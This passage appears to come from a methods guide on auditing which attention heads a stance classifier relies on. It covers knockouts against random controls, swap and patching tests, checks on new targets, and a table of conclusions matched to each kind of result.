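| The 12 chosen heads, from other words with similar weights | 69 |

Blocking any of the 20 random sets did less damage than blocking the chosen one. If the chosen heads were no different from the others, this would happen by luck about once in 21 audits. But random heads may put so little weight on the target that blocking them changes almost nothing. The last row controls for this by removing about as much attention from the same heads.

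How the auditor blocks the links also matters. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) redirects a blocked head's attention to the first token, the usual attention sink, so that the head doesn't read more from other words.

The set of selected heads should also be small. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares each selected set with an equal number of random unselected heads, which becomes difficult when the selection is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of a model's 1,024 heads. The group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few left for a matched control. In another model, the group contained a quarter of the heads, and removing random sets of that size also did considerable damage.

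Even a clear result doesn't show that the 12 heads carry the identity of the target. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a head in a Qwen model that seemed to carry the instruction to add or subtract clock times. Removing five heads, including this one, damaged the model's answers about clock times much more than its answers to other tasks. Restoring this head's normal output in the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it.

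Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. It rose more, by 1.34, when the output came from another subtraction prompt, so the head wasn't carrying a specific instruction to add. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the heads tested this way, though the tests don't rule out that other parts of the models carry such instructions.

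The auditor can run the same test by keeping the text the same and replacing the 12 heads' outputs on a question about the bus drivers with their outputs on a question about the tram line. If this changes the label from "for" to "against", but using outputs from a reworded question about the bus drivers doesn't change it, the heads probably carry information about which target the question names.

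Finally, the auditor tests the same 12 heads on 100 sentences about new targets, such as a library and a car park, that were not used to choose the heads. The classifier gets both labels right for 72 of the sentences. Blocking the chosen heads lowers this to 45, while blocking random heads leaves it between 68 and 73.

The table shows what the auditor could write after these results, and after others that the same tests might have produced.

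| Result | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| The label rarely changes when the target changes | "The classifier does not distinguish these targets in these texts." |
| The label changes with the target, but not when the opinions change places | "The classifier responds to the target's name but not to what the text says about it." |
| The classifier passes both tests | "In these texts, the label depends on the target and on what the text says about it." |
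| Some heads attend strongly to the target | "These heads read from the target's position." |
| Blocking the chosen heads does no more damage than the controls | "We have not found the heads that the classifier needs for this task." |
| Blocking the chosen heads does much more damage than the controls | "The classifier relies on these links to distinguish the targets in these texts." |
| The knockout result also holds for new targets | "It relies on the same links for the new targets we tested." |
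| The classifier distinguishes new targets, but blocking the heads has little effect | "It can distinguish the new targets without these links." |
| The classifier fails the swap test on new targets | "Our findings apply only to the original targets." |

If the classifier passed the behavioural tests, it must be getting information about the target even when a knockout has no effect. Other heads may have compensated, or earlier layers may already have copied the information to the question mark. The auditor could block more positions and layers to look for it, but should keep the finding that the label depends on the target.
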